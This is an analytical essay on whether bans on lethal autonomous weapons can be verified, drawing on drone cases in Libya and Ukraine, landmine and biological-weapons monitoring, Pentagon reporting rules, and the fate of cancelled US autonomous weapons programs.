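The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) investigated violations of the arms embargo on that country. It wrote that in 2020, armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that attacks by crashing into its target. According to the panel, these weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

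The panel's wording does not show that a robot hunted people on its own, though many people took this as the first report of one doing so. The panel wrote that drones *or* autonomous weapons attacked the convoys, so it did not attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. Even if a weapon was programmed to work without a link, its crew may not have used it that way. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. In a footnote to its account of the fighting, the panel lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media, but does not mention flight logs or code from a Kargu-2.

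The Turkish denials did not settle the matter. Kallenborn reports that Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology. The manufacturer, STM, denied that it had any autonomous strike capability, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, describes the drone as able to operate both autonomously and manually.

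If the Kargu-2 can attack both with and without human control, inspecting an intact one would not show which mode a crew had selected for an earlier attack with another. The panel had enough evidence to list the drone among Turkey's violations of the embargo, because it only had to establish that a Kargu-2 was in Libya and who had sent it. Checking compliance with a rule on human control requires knowing how someone used the weapon, which the panel could not have established from a photograph of the hardware. If Turkey or its Libyan allies had kept a sealed recording of the attack, it might have cleared them.

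### Russian drones with AI processors

Ukraine has had much more wreckage to examine. In 2025 a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, said that a new version of Russia's Shahed attack drone, the MS001, could find and strike targets without outside commands. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, Klochkov cited the computer inside, a Jetson Orin. This small civilian module, made by the American company Nvidia, can run image-recognition software.

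The computer shows that the drone could run such software, but not what software it ran. Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, counted nine entries for Nvidia parts in Ukraine's public database of foreign components in November 2026. Some came from Zala reconnaissance drones. Ukrainian intelligence officers were more careful than Klochkov when they found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile in August 2026. They announced in the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) that the part "may indicate" the use of AI.

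The best-documented case is an attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence that Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators gave to the *New York Times*. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones contained Jetson Orin computers with unencrypted data, so investigators could view terrain images used for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognize and attack.

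The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody steered these drones in flight. But the drones could still have been flying to coordinates entered in advance, using the camera and computer only to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images. The code was decisive because it showed that the drones could look for targets as well as landmarks. Investigators had the code only because Russia left the module unprotected. Russia could encrypt the next batch and fit dummy antennas for very little money.

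Some of the evidence about the drone that killed the three people comes from several similar drones that failed to detonate. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two of these, each with its computer, but the *Times* did not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin modules, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), but it could not confirm from a photograph what Russia had loaded onto them. Because Ukraine is a party to the war, an international inspector would want to examine the code independently and know who had handled the modules since the crashes. Without that record, Russia could claim that Ukraine had planted the code.

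It is also uncertain whether the drone had selected a target. Operators sent it towards the gas station, where its software was apparently meant to pick out propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that on the way it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Maps and a list of target types show what the software could do, but only a log of the drone's last seconds could show whether it had already selected a tank when it crashed.

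Even with such a log, Russia could argue that its personnel had chosen the target, the gas station, and that the drone had only picked which part of it to hit. This resembles the automatic terminal guidance that both armies already use, in which an operator picks an object and the drone locks onto it. But here no operator ever saw the tank, and a drone that can recognize tanks at one gas station can presumably do so elsewhere. Under a definition based on capability, that would probably make it an autonomous weapon. Under a rule that a person must choose each target, the answer would depend on whether the target was the station or the tank.

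### Nothing to examine before the first attack

Ukraine had some warning before the July attack. Investigators had already found similar wreckage, with a camera and computer but no antenna, and Ukrainian officials say Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But Ukraine had this wreckage only because Russia was testing on a city it was already attacking. When a state at peace tests a drone over its own territory, its engineers can collect the wreckage before other states can examine it.

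The sealed records have the same limitation. A state that revives a cancelled program has no attacks to record until it goes to war, and the recordings from its ordinary, remotely controlled drones will all be genuine. Gubrud and Altmann meant the records to work alongside other measures. Their treaty would require states to declare the programs they were ending, which would at least give monitors a list to start from. Gubrud also wanted regular inspections of the sites where states develop, test and build remotely operated weapons.

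They also argued that a militarily powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which a state would find difficult to hide. This may be right for a new swarm designed to attack major weapons. It is less clear for a software change to a drone already in service, and in either case the argument depends on observers who can recognize the tests. A state could restart a cancelled program, store the finished drones for ten years and pass every audit in the meantime.

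## The view that openness and outside scrutiny can make promises credible

Sealed records and wreckage help only after an attack. Campaigners against autonomous weapons believe that once a treaty had clearly banned the work, journalists and private organizations could watch for a revival in peacetime, without inspectors. Advocates of confidence-building measures want governments to disclose their policies, weapons reviews and accidents now, whether or not a ban follows.

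### A clear ban and its stigma

Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty against developing, producing or using weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would also ban weapons that pick out people by data such as weight, heat or sound. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce, and that they stigmatize the weapon, which can influence armed groups and even states that never join.

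A ban on development would change what a monitor has to prove. A journalist who found a ministry's contract for autonomous target selection could publish it and ask the minister to explain, without having to establish what a drone's software does, as an inspector who accuses a state of cheating must. Under the elements that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026, which mostly concern use, the minister could reply that the contract is legal. A CNAS review of past arms control supports part of this reasoning. It found that simple rules, such as "no gas", worked better than ambiguous ones because states knew what to expect of themselves and their adversaries.

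Human Rights Watch also draws a parallel with landmines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that explode when a person comes near, but allows those that a watching soldier detonates. Some mines, such as the American Claymore, can be set off by either a tripwire or a hand-held trigger. The parties may keep Claymores for use with the trigger, and outsiders largely have to trust them not to use the tripwires. The treaty has therefore operated for decades with hardware that is legal in one mode and illegal in another, although a tripwire, unlike a line of code, is visible.

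Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a way around the CCW's consensus rule. A state may propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN would convene a negotiating conference open to all states. This is plausible, since seventy parties favoured negotiations in September, but it is easier for a government to express support at a meeting than to agree in writing to negotiate without the United States and Russia. Campaigners obtained the landmine treaty in a similar way, by leaving the CCW after its talks in 1996 had produced only restrictions.

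CNAS cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban succeeds if nearly every state ratifies it but the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Campaigners reply that stigma affects those states anyway. Autonomous weapons carry little stigma so far. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what was probably the first lethal attack by autonomous drones, about two years earlier, when a swarm of ten killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy talked about it openly: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A campaigner could fairly answer that nobody had banned the weapon yet.

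### How the Landmine Monitor works

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which had lobbied for the 1997 treaty, set up the Landmine Monitor (later the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor) in 1998 to check whether governments kept their word. The monitor's researchers have no right to enter factories or bases.

The researchers start with what governments report. Each party to the treaty must send the UN a yearly account of its stockpiles, the mines it keeps for training, its mined areas and the closure or conversion of its factories, but only around half have done so in recent years. The researchers compare these accounts with official statements, press reports, videos, casualty records and what deminers find in the ground. They also send governments questions, and they publish the results country by country.

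The Monitor lists a country as a producer unless it has renounced production. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and in recent years the list has included about a dozen countries. Several of them are probably not making mines now but have not ruled it out. To get off the list, a government has to promise publicly not to produce them.

The American case shows what the method can and cannot detect. The United States last made antipersonnel mines in 1997 and never joined the treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration renounced further production, and the Monitor took the country off its list. In 2020 the Trump administration withdrew that promise, and the Monitor put it back. American policy has changed again since. The Monitor recorded the 2014 and 2020 changes accurately, but it was tracking announcements, since no American factory started or stopped making mines between those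 years.

Detecting secret production takes physical evidence. Investigators in Ukraine found Russian mines marked with manufacturing dates as recent as 2021, but a drone's casing will not show when its owner last changed the software. A monitor for autonomous weapons modelled on landmine monitoring would probably be good at recording governments' promises and noticing when they withdrew them. It would be much worse at noticing when a government secretly broke a promise it still claimed to keep.

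The Monitor's independence is also open to question, because campaigners run it and Human Rights Watch has long led its research on government policy. But governments can publicly correct its mistakes and have an incentive to do so.

### Five states leave the landmine treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. The treaty requires six months' notice, and the last of the five departures took effect in February 2026. Finnish and Lithuanian officials said they planned to start producing mines. The treaty did not let Ukraine withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for either.

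This is a serious problem for the argument from stigma. The five states are democracies with a free press and active campaign groups, so stigma should have worked there if it works anywhere, but it did not outweigh the fear of invasion. CNAS had concluded in 2022 that a weapon's military value is the most important influence on whether states want to give it up, and that international disapproval does not restrain armies at war. Fear of retaliation can restrain them, but Finland had no Russian restraint to preserve by giving up mines, since Russia was already using them on a large scale in Ukraine.

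However, the five states left openly, and nobody has shown that any of them secretly made mines before leaving. A campaigner can take this as a sign that the norm against cheating survived even though the norm against mines did not, while a sceptic would say that leaving was so easy that nobody needed to cheat. Both may be right. Either way, their neighbours had at least six months' warning, far more than they could expect from trying to detect a two-week software update.

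The departing states also had to rebuild what they had given up. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. A state that renounced autonomous weapons could delete its targeting software in front of witnesses but keep a copy. The notice period would then matter more than it does for mines, because it might be the only delay before the state could rearm.

### Disclosure without a treaty

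Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in *AI and International Stability* (2021) for confidence-building measures, which do not require any state to give up a weapon. They suggested, among other measures, that governments explain their policies publicly and share information about how they test AI systems. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vehicles, modelled on the one American and Soviet navies had used since 1972 to avoid collisions at sea.

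Openness is attractive because a government can choose disclosures that expose few secrets. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why states refuse inspections that would help an enemy, but publishing the number of weapons a ministry reviewed last year would reveal almost nothing to a rival about a drone's code. CNAS argues that verification requires enough transparency, which need not come from a formal system, and that states can supplement it with their own intelligence.

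Regular disclosure also helps outsiders notice changes. Suppose a ministry reports every year that it has reviewed no autonomous weapons, and then one year declines to answer. This would not prove that it had revived a program, but outsiders would know what to ask about. A published accident report could reveal even more, because it would confirm that a weapon existed and had an autonomous mode.

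Some governments have accepted a mild form of openness. The State Department issued a political declaration on military AI in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Endorsing states are supposed to release appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each decides what is appropriate. A government that meant to cheat could still endorse the declaration and publish a good policy.

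### Self-reporting on biological weapons

The longest trial of self-reporting is under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans a whole class of weapons and has no inspectors. Since 1987 its parties have exchanged yearly declarations covering high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, policy on publishing research, relevant laws, vaccine factories, and any offensive or defensive program since 1946. The question about past programs would be worth copying for autonomous weapons, because the answers would give monitors a list of those programs and the places where people had worked on them.

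The parties made a political commitment to submit the declarations, but it is not legally binding. Only about a third submitted them in the early 2000s, and the share has since risen to around half of the more than 180 parties. A small UN office collects the declarations but does not check them, and many governments let only other parties read theirs.

When so many honest states fail to report, a missing form tells outsiders very little. Suppose that 2% of states are cheating, that cheats never file, and that half of the honest states do not file either. The chance that a state without a form is cheating is then

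0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 4%

If 95% of honest states filed, the same calculation would give

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

Outsiders would then have good reason to look more closely at the few states that had not filed. The calculation assumes that cheats do not file, but the Soviet Union filed declarations while running a large secret weapons program. A false declaration at least commits a government to a specific claim, which a defector or a satellite image may later contradict.

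States tried to add stronger checks in the 1990s, but negotiations on a legally binding protocol broke down in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In 2022 they set up a working group on the subject, which decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the talks in Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

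By the end of that session, on 21 August, delegates had agreed on the text about confidence-building measures and on nearly all the paragraphs about verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the verification paragraphs concern what future discussions might cover, so even complete success would give the parties only an agenda for talking about verification, half a century after the convention came into force. The agreement is also provisional, because no state has to stand by any paragraph unless every state accepts the whole report. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

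Biology is a hard case because a vaccine factory has obvious peaceful uses. A declaration about military drones would cover fewer sites, most of them controlled by one ministry. But armies disclose much less about their drones than health ministries do about vaccines.

### What the Pentagon has to report

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last published a revision in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service explains that senior officials must approve a covered weapon twice, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first stage, and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. The deputy secretary can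 waive the senior review for "urgent military need".

The directive exempts weapons that have no autonomous mode. A drone that always waits for an operator's approval therefore needs no senior review until someone decides to add a mode that does not require approval. Adding such a mode is the kind of revival that is hardest to see from outside, but under the directive it should produce paperwork.

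Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Because the directive is public, outsiders can check officials' statements against it. In June 2026 a defense official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not require that. The Congressional Research Service points out that it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean manual control, and that it provides for weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention.

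Outsiders know much less about how the department applies the directive. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that in 2023, after the revision, officials repeatedly refused to say whether any had. Michael Horowitz, who had argued for more openness two years earlier, by then ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities and was among the officials who declined to discuss particular weapons. Another official said that the review process had started but that the details were "not unclassified".

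The change from an answer to a refusal is weak evidence that a weapon is under review. If none were, the easiest course for the department would have been to repeat its 2019 answer. But officials may have decided not to comment on any weapon, so that a later refusal would not reveal that one was under review.

For fiscal 2025, Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to report annually through the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. For fiscal 2026, it added legal reviews to that report and required notice of every waiver within 30 days. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) requires each notice to describe the weapon, explain the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The duty also applies to "any successor directive", so it would survive a renaming of the policy, but the Pentagon could still avoid it by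 dropping the senior review, because there would then be nothing to waive.

These reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses of Congress. The waiver notices must be unclassified, but they may have a classified annex, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. A foreign government learns mainly that American legislators are supposed to be told of any revival. That has some value, because a secret revival would have to get past dozens of legislators and their staff, some of whom belong to the opposing party. But a rival of the United States has no particular reason to trust Congress to tell it about one.

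### The 2026 order and the next defense bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) discussed what it should contain, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. The defense committees should know which, because a fiscal 2024 law entitles them to a description of any change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

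Individual legislators have to ask for information. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the update on 12 June. One was whether allies receive briefings when the United States fields autonomous weapons on their territory or moves them through it. He had received no answer when NOTUS reported on the letter about a week later, but his deadline had not yet passed. The letter itself discloses the name of the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, and an address at US Special Operations Command.

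The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would write the review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by changing its own policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that the draft would require weapons to keep records of their target selection data and logic, and the department to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These records resemble the ones Gubrud and Altmann wanted, but no outsider would hold a hash to show whether the army had altered them. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would report incidents to Congress, so this information too would reach the public only if someone passed it on. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, while the department's budget request would cut that office's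 funds by two-thirds.

### What reaches the public anyway

Much of what outsiders know about American autonomous weapons comes from auditors, suppliers and reporters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the office overseeing the Pentagon's use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some weapons and other AI projects did not closely follow the department's own guidelines. A foreign analyst could reasonably conclude that American promises of careful review deserve less trust than the written policy suggests.

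In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures it had never before taken against a prominent American technology firm. The dispute showed that the Pentagon wanted to be free of those limits, but not that it had a particular weapon in mind. A state that developed its software in a government laboratory would not reveal its intentions through a dispute with a supplier.

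Reporters also obtain documents that officials did not mean to publish. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November on a planned command that would unite the American military's scattered drone efforts. The memo names the two officials in charge and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. It would be useful to anyone looking for a renamed program, but it would not show which of the command's drones can attack without an operator's approval.

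## Whether cancelled autonomous weapons programs come back

Occasional checks would be enough if cancelled weapons programs rarely came back, but if they usually returned within a few years, a cancellation would do little to reassure a worried neighbour without continued monitoring. Five American programs allow a rough comparison. Not all of them would have produced autonomous weapons as the CCW experts define them, which affects how many count as having returned.

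| Program and end date | Main reason for ending | What survived | What came later | Gap | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, 1994 | Crews feared hitting merchant ships | The Tomahawk missile family | A new anti-ship Tomahawk with a data link | More than 20 years | Yes |
| Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, 2006 | Leaders feared attacks on the wrong targets | Seeker, guidance, contractor | The Army's Loitering Attack Missile | None (they overlapped) | Yes, through the contractor |
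| Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems, 2006 | Pentagon restructuring | The Navy's experimental aircraft | The unarmed X-47B, then new Air Force combat drones | About 5 years for the X-47B, more than 10 for the combat drones | Yes |
| Armed Robotic Vehicle, about 2009 | Cost and doubts about its usefulness | The Army's wish for armed robots | The Robotic Combat Vehicle | Roughly 10 years | Yes |
| Replicator, 2025 | Reorganization after a missed target | Drones, contracts, most of the portfolio | The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | None | Yes, after press reports |

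### A missile that searched for its own targets

The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) would have been an autonomous weapon under almost any definition. The US Air Force wanted a small missile that could find mobile missile launchers, whose crews fired and then drove away before aircraft arrived. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, the missile was about 30 inches long, weighed 90 to 100 pounds and had a small jet engine that would keep it in the air for about half an hour.

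An aircraft would release the missile from a safe distance. The missile would fly to its search area, scan the ground with a laser radar that measured the shapes of objects, and compare those shapes with a library of targets. If it found a match, it would select where to hit and how to detonate its warhead, for example as a rod against heavy armour or as fragments against soft targets. The crew would choose the area and the types of target but not the particular vehicle, much like a crew that launches a Harpy.

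The Air Force wanted to pay less than $30,000 per missile, in 1994 dollars, if it bought 12,000 of them. A low price mattered because a missile that searches for its target may not find one. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre (2018) interviewed Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which could also search for targets by itself. McGrath would not have wanted to fire such an expensive weapon without good evidence that an enemy ship was there.

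LOCAAS grew out of a research effort that began in 1990. Warwick, a journalist at Flight International, reported that the original, unpowered version made three successful flights. In December 1998 the Air Force's research laboratory gave Lockheed Martin a $32.9 million contract for a powered prototype. The Air Force had already approved a plan to combine LOCAAS with a small bomb in a single program starting in fiscal 2003, so it apparently still expected to field something. The powered version flew in tests in 2003 and 2005. Lockheed counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory's program was due to end in mid-2006.

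Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the missile never entered service because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A data link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to jam.

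This is probably at least part of the truth, but Work was writing fifteen years later, in a paper that cites LOCAAS as proof of the American military's caution. By October 2005 the developers had already tried the remedy he describes. In a test that month, the missile flew with an operator in the loop and changed course for a new target, according to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005). LOCAAS may also have ended because the experiments were finished and no military service wanted to pay for production. That often happens to laboratory programs, and a Lockheed Martin (2003) vice president had called LOCAAS "a laboratory program".

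McGrath gave a similar reason for the Navy's loss of interest in its anti-ship Tomahawk, which was in service from 1982 to 1994. The missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship in its path. McGrath called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire", and he wanted a future missile to have a data link. The Navy has since developed another anti-ship Tomahawk that operators can redirect in flight. The Navy therefore gave up the first one over a practical problem that engineers could solve, not because it had decided that machines should never choose targets.

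### What Lockheed kept

LOCAAS technology was already going into another weapon before the program ended. In *Smack 'em Flattens Targets*, an early 2006 article, Robinson quotes a Lockheed director who said the laser-radar seeker was "migrating directly" into the Army's Loitering Attack Missile. The two weapons also shared guidance systems and satellite-navigation receivers. In December 2005, about six months before LOCAAS was due to end, a version of the Army missile with a new airframe made its first flight at the same Florida base where LOCAAS had flown.

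Lockheed was also developing the Surveilling Miniature Attack Cruise Missile, a longer-range version of LOCAAS with a two-way data link and a seeker that combined three sensors. The company was using its own money, with no American government funding, and was offering the missile to Britain as well. A monitor who looked only for government programs would have missed this work, although Lockheed discussed it freely with a trade magazine.

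The Army missile's intended degree of autonomy is unclear. A manager on the project told Robinson that it would search for its target, report the location and wait for instructions. Later in the same article, the manager said that you could "simply tell it where to go, what to kill" and it would do the rest. Both descriptions may have been accurate, since one missile can have two modes. In that case, waiting for instructions, the main safeguard LOCAAS had lacked, would have been optional in its successor.

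The Army missile never entered service either. The Army had not yet funded its full development in early 2006, and in 2010 it cancelled the launcher project that included the missile. Scharre wrote in 2018 that militaries had been able to build simple weapons of this kind for decades, but that only the Harpy was in use. The seeker moved to another missile without any gap, but the United States went at least twelve years without fielding a weapon like LOCAAS. In 2006, an observer would have had reason to worry that the research was continuing, but not that American forces had such a weapon.

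### Replicator becomes the DAWG

Replicator is a simpler case because officials have said the work continued. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 as a way to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) explains that if American forces spread their firepower over thousands of cheap drones, an enemy would have more targets to find and might have to use expensive interceptors on them.

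The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had until August 2025 to get thousands of drones to the troops. The Pentagon named a few of the drones it chose, including the Switchblade 600, which attacks by crashing into its target, and the Ghost-X, a small helicopter drone. It also hired seven companies to provide software for autonomy and for commanding the drones. It disclosed little else, and some members of Congress complained that information was hard to get. Nothing it disclosed shows that any of the drones could select a target by itself.

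By Replicator's deadline, troops had received only hundreds of drones. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first part of Replicator until that summer, said thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line. Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* attributes the shortfall to drones that were unreliable, too expensive or unfinished, and to the lack of software that could command large mixed swarms. Replicator also had no budget line of its own. These practical problems would not have given the Pentagon a reason to stop wanting the drones.

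In late August 2025 a defense official spoke of a "successful transition" of proven Replicator capabilities to their users and declined to say more. On 18 November The Washington Times (2025) reported a Pentagon statement that the entire portfolio had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within US Special Operations Command. The Pentagon had answered the newspaper's questions only after the newspaper published an article about the shortfall. Outsiders therefore waited almost three months for official confirmation of where the work had gone, even though the United States has a free press and the Pentagon had no treaty violation to hide.

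"Entire" was also an exaggeration, because Replicator had a second part, on defence against small drones. Its resources had already gone to a different task force under a memo of 27 August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon announced the first purchase for this part in January 2026. Someone who followed only the DAWG would have lost track of the counter-drone work.

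In December 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said of the program, "It's been renamed from Replicator, but the quality of it is the same," according to Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'*. Somewhat more than the name had changed, however. The work had a new director and a new parent command, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on the same panel that the group, known as the DAWG, was working on larger one-way attack drones. At a March 2026 hearing, the chairman said the DAWG would also lead on small uncrewed boats, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

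Even the new name is hard to track because officials use it inconsistently. Paparo called the group an "autonomous warfighting group", and at the Senate hearing a Pentagon program manager who worked closely with it called it the Defense Autonomous Working Group. An analyst searching documents for its official name would have missed both references.

The reorganization has continued since. *Under new management* (Williams 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is planned for 2027 and will be led by a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes a temporary team, Project Agincourt, that will prepare for the launch. The command needs legislation, but according to the November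 memo that Vincent obtained, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not provide it.

Replicator was only one of the drone efforts that the command is supposed to unite, and it is still unclear whether the command will absorb the DAWG. The command therefore may not count as the third organization to run Replicator, although the two are linked through Owen West, who leads Project Agincourt. He came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which had run Replicator, and had testified beside the DAWG's director in March.

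### Combat drones and armed robots

Whether cancelled programs come back depends heavily on what one counts, as the Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program shows. The Air Force, the Navy and the research agency DARPA wanted a stealthy uncrewed aircraft that could jam and attack air defences. The Pentagon scrapped and restructured the program in its 2006 defence review. Scharre finds this curious because defence budgets were booming and the military was sending thousands of drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. He points to the Air Force's resistance to using uncrewed aircraft in combat.

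The Navy kept one branch of the work going after the cancellation but dropped its combat mission. Its two experimental X-47B aircraft flew from 2011 to 2015, landed on a carrier by themselves and refuelled in flight. They carried no weapons or targeting sensors. The Navy then chose to develop a tanker drone.

The Air Force has revived the mission of its cancelled combat drone program through a new program. In 2018, Scharre wrote that the service still had not restarted a combat drone program. But the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) was developing cheap uncrewed aircraft, including the Valkyrie, which cost less than three million dollars. AFRL says this research contributed to its later programs for autonomous aircraft that work with other aircraft. The Air Force now has a Collaborative Combat Aircraft program. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), such programs aim to leave the final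 decision to use force to a human.

The uncrewed aircraft returned after about five years, and the uncrewed combat aircraft after more than ten. An aircraft that chooses its own targets has not returned, and the original program may not have produced one anyway. Adding that ability might take little further work. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reported that new American weapons were being designed to need human approval but would require only minor modifications to act without it.

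The US Army also returned to armed ground robots after cancelling them. It cancelled Future Combat Systems, a huge modernization program, in 2009 and ended the last version of its Armed Robotic Vehicle two years later. Within a decade it was working on a Robotic Combat Vehicle. It stopped that program in 2025 and soon asked companies for something cheaper. In both programs, soldiers were supposed to fire the weapons by remote control, so the Army's continued interest in armed robots is not an example of an autonomous weapon coming back.

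In two European cases, the link between the cancelled program and later weapons is even weaker. Britain rushed to prepare Fire Shadow, a loitering munition, for Afghanistan, but never used it there and cancelled it in the 2010s. The British army has since tried out loitering munitions from other companies. In the 2000s, Germany cancelled Taifun, an attack drone designed to find vehicles with a radar seeker. It has recently ordered loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark, both founded in the 2020s. The German army wanted such a weapon again, but there is no obvious link between Taifun and the new drones.

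These cases provide no basis for estimating how often programs return in Russia, China, Israel or South Korea. Some of these states kept weapons of a kind the United States gave up. The US Navy retired CAPTOR, a moored mine that launched a torpedo at passing submarines, while Scharre reports that Russia and China still used a similar mine in 2018. Israel made a later version of the Harpy, the Harop, with a link to an operator, but it had not cancelled the original.

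### Why a company's refusal is not a cancellation

When a company stops working on a military project, the ministry still has the requirement, money and data, and can hire another company. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which uses AI to find and track objects in drone and satellite footage. The project continued, and the Center for Public Integrity reported in 2019 that Clarifai, a smaller AI company, was among those working on it.

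In early 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. That July, the Pentagon awarded Google and three other companies AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Google's return to military work did not revive a cancelled program, because the Pentagon had never cancelled Maven.

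Anthropic received another of the four contracts. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was not reliable enough, but that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", so he did not rule them out permanently. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the order in court.

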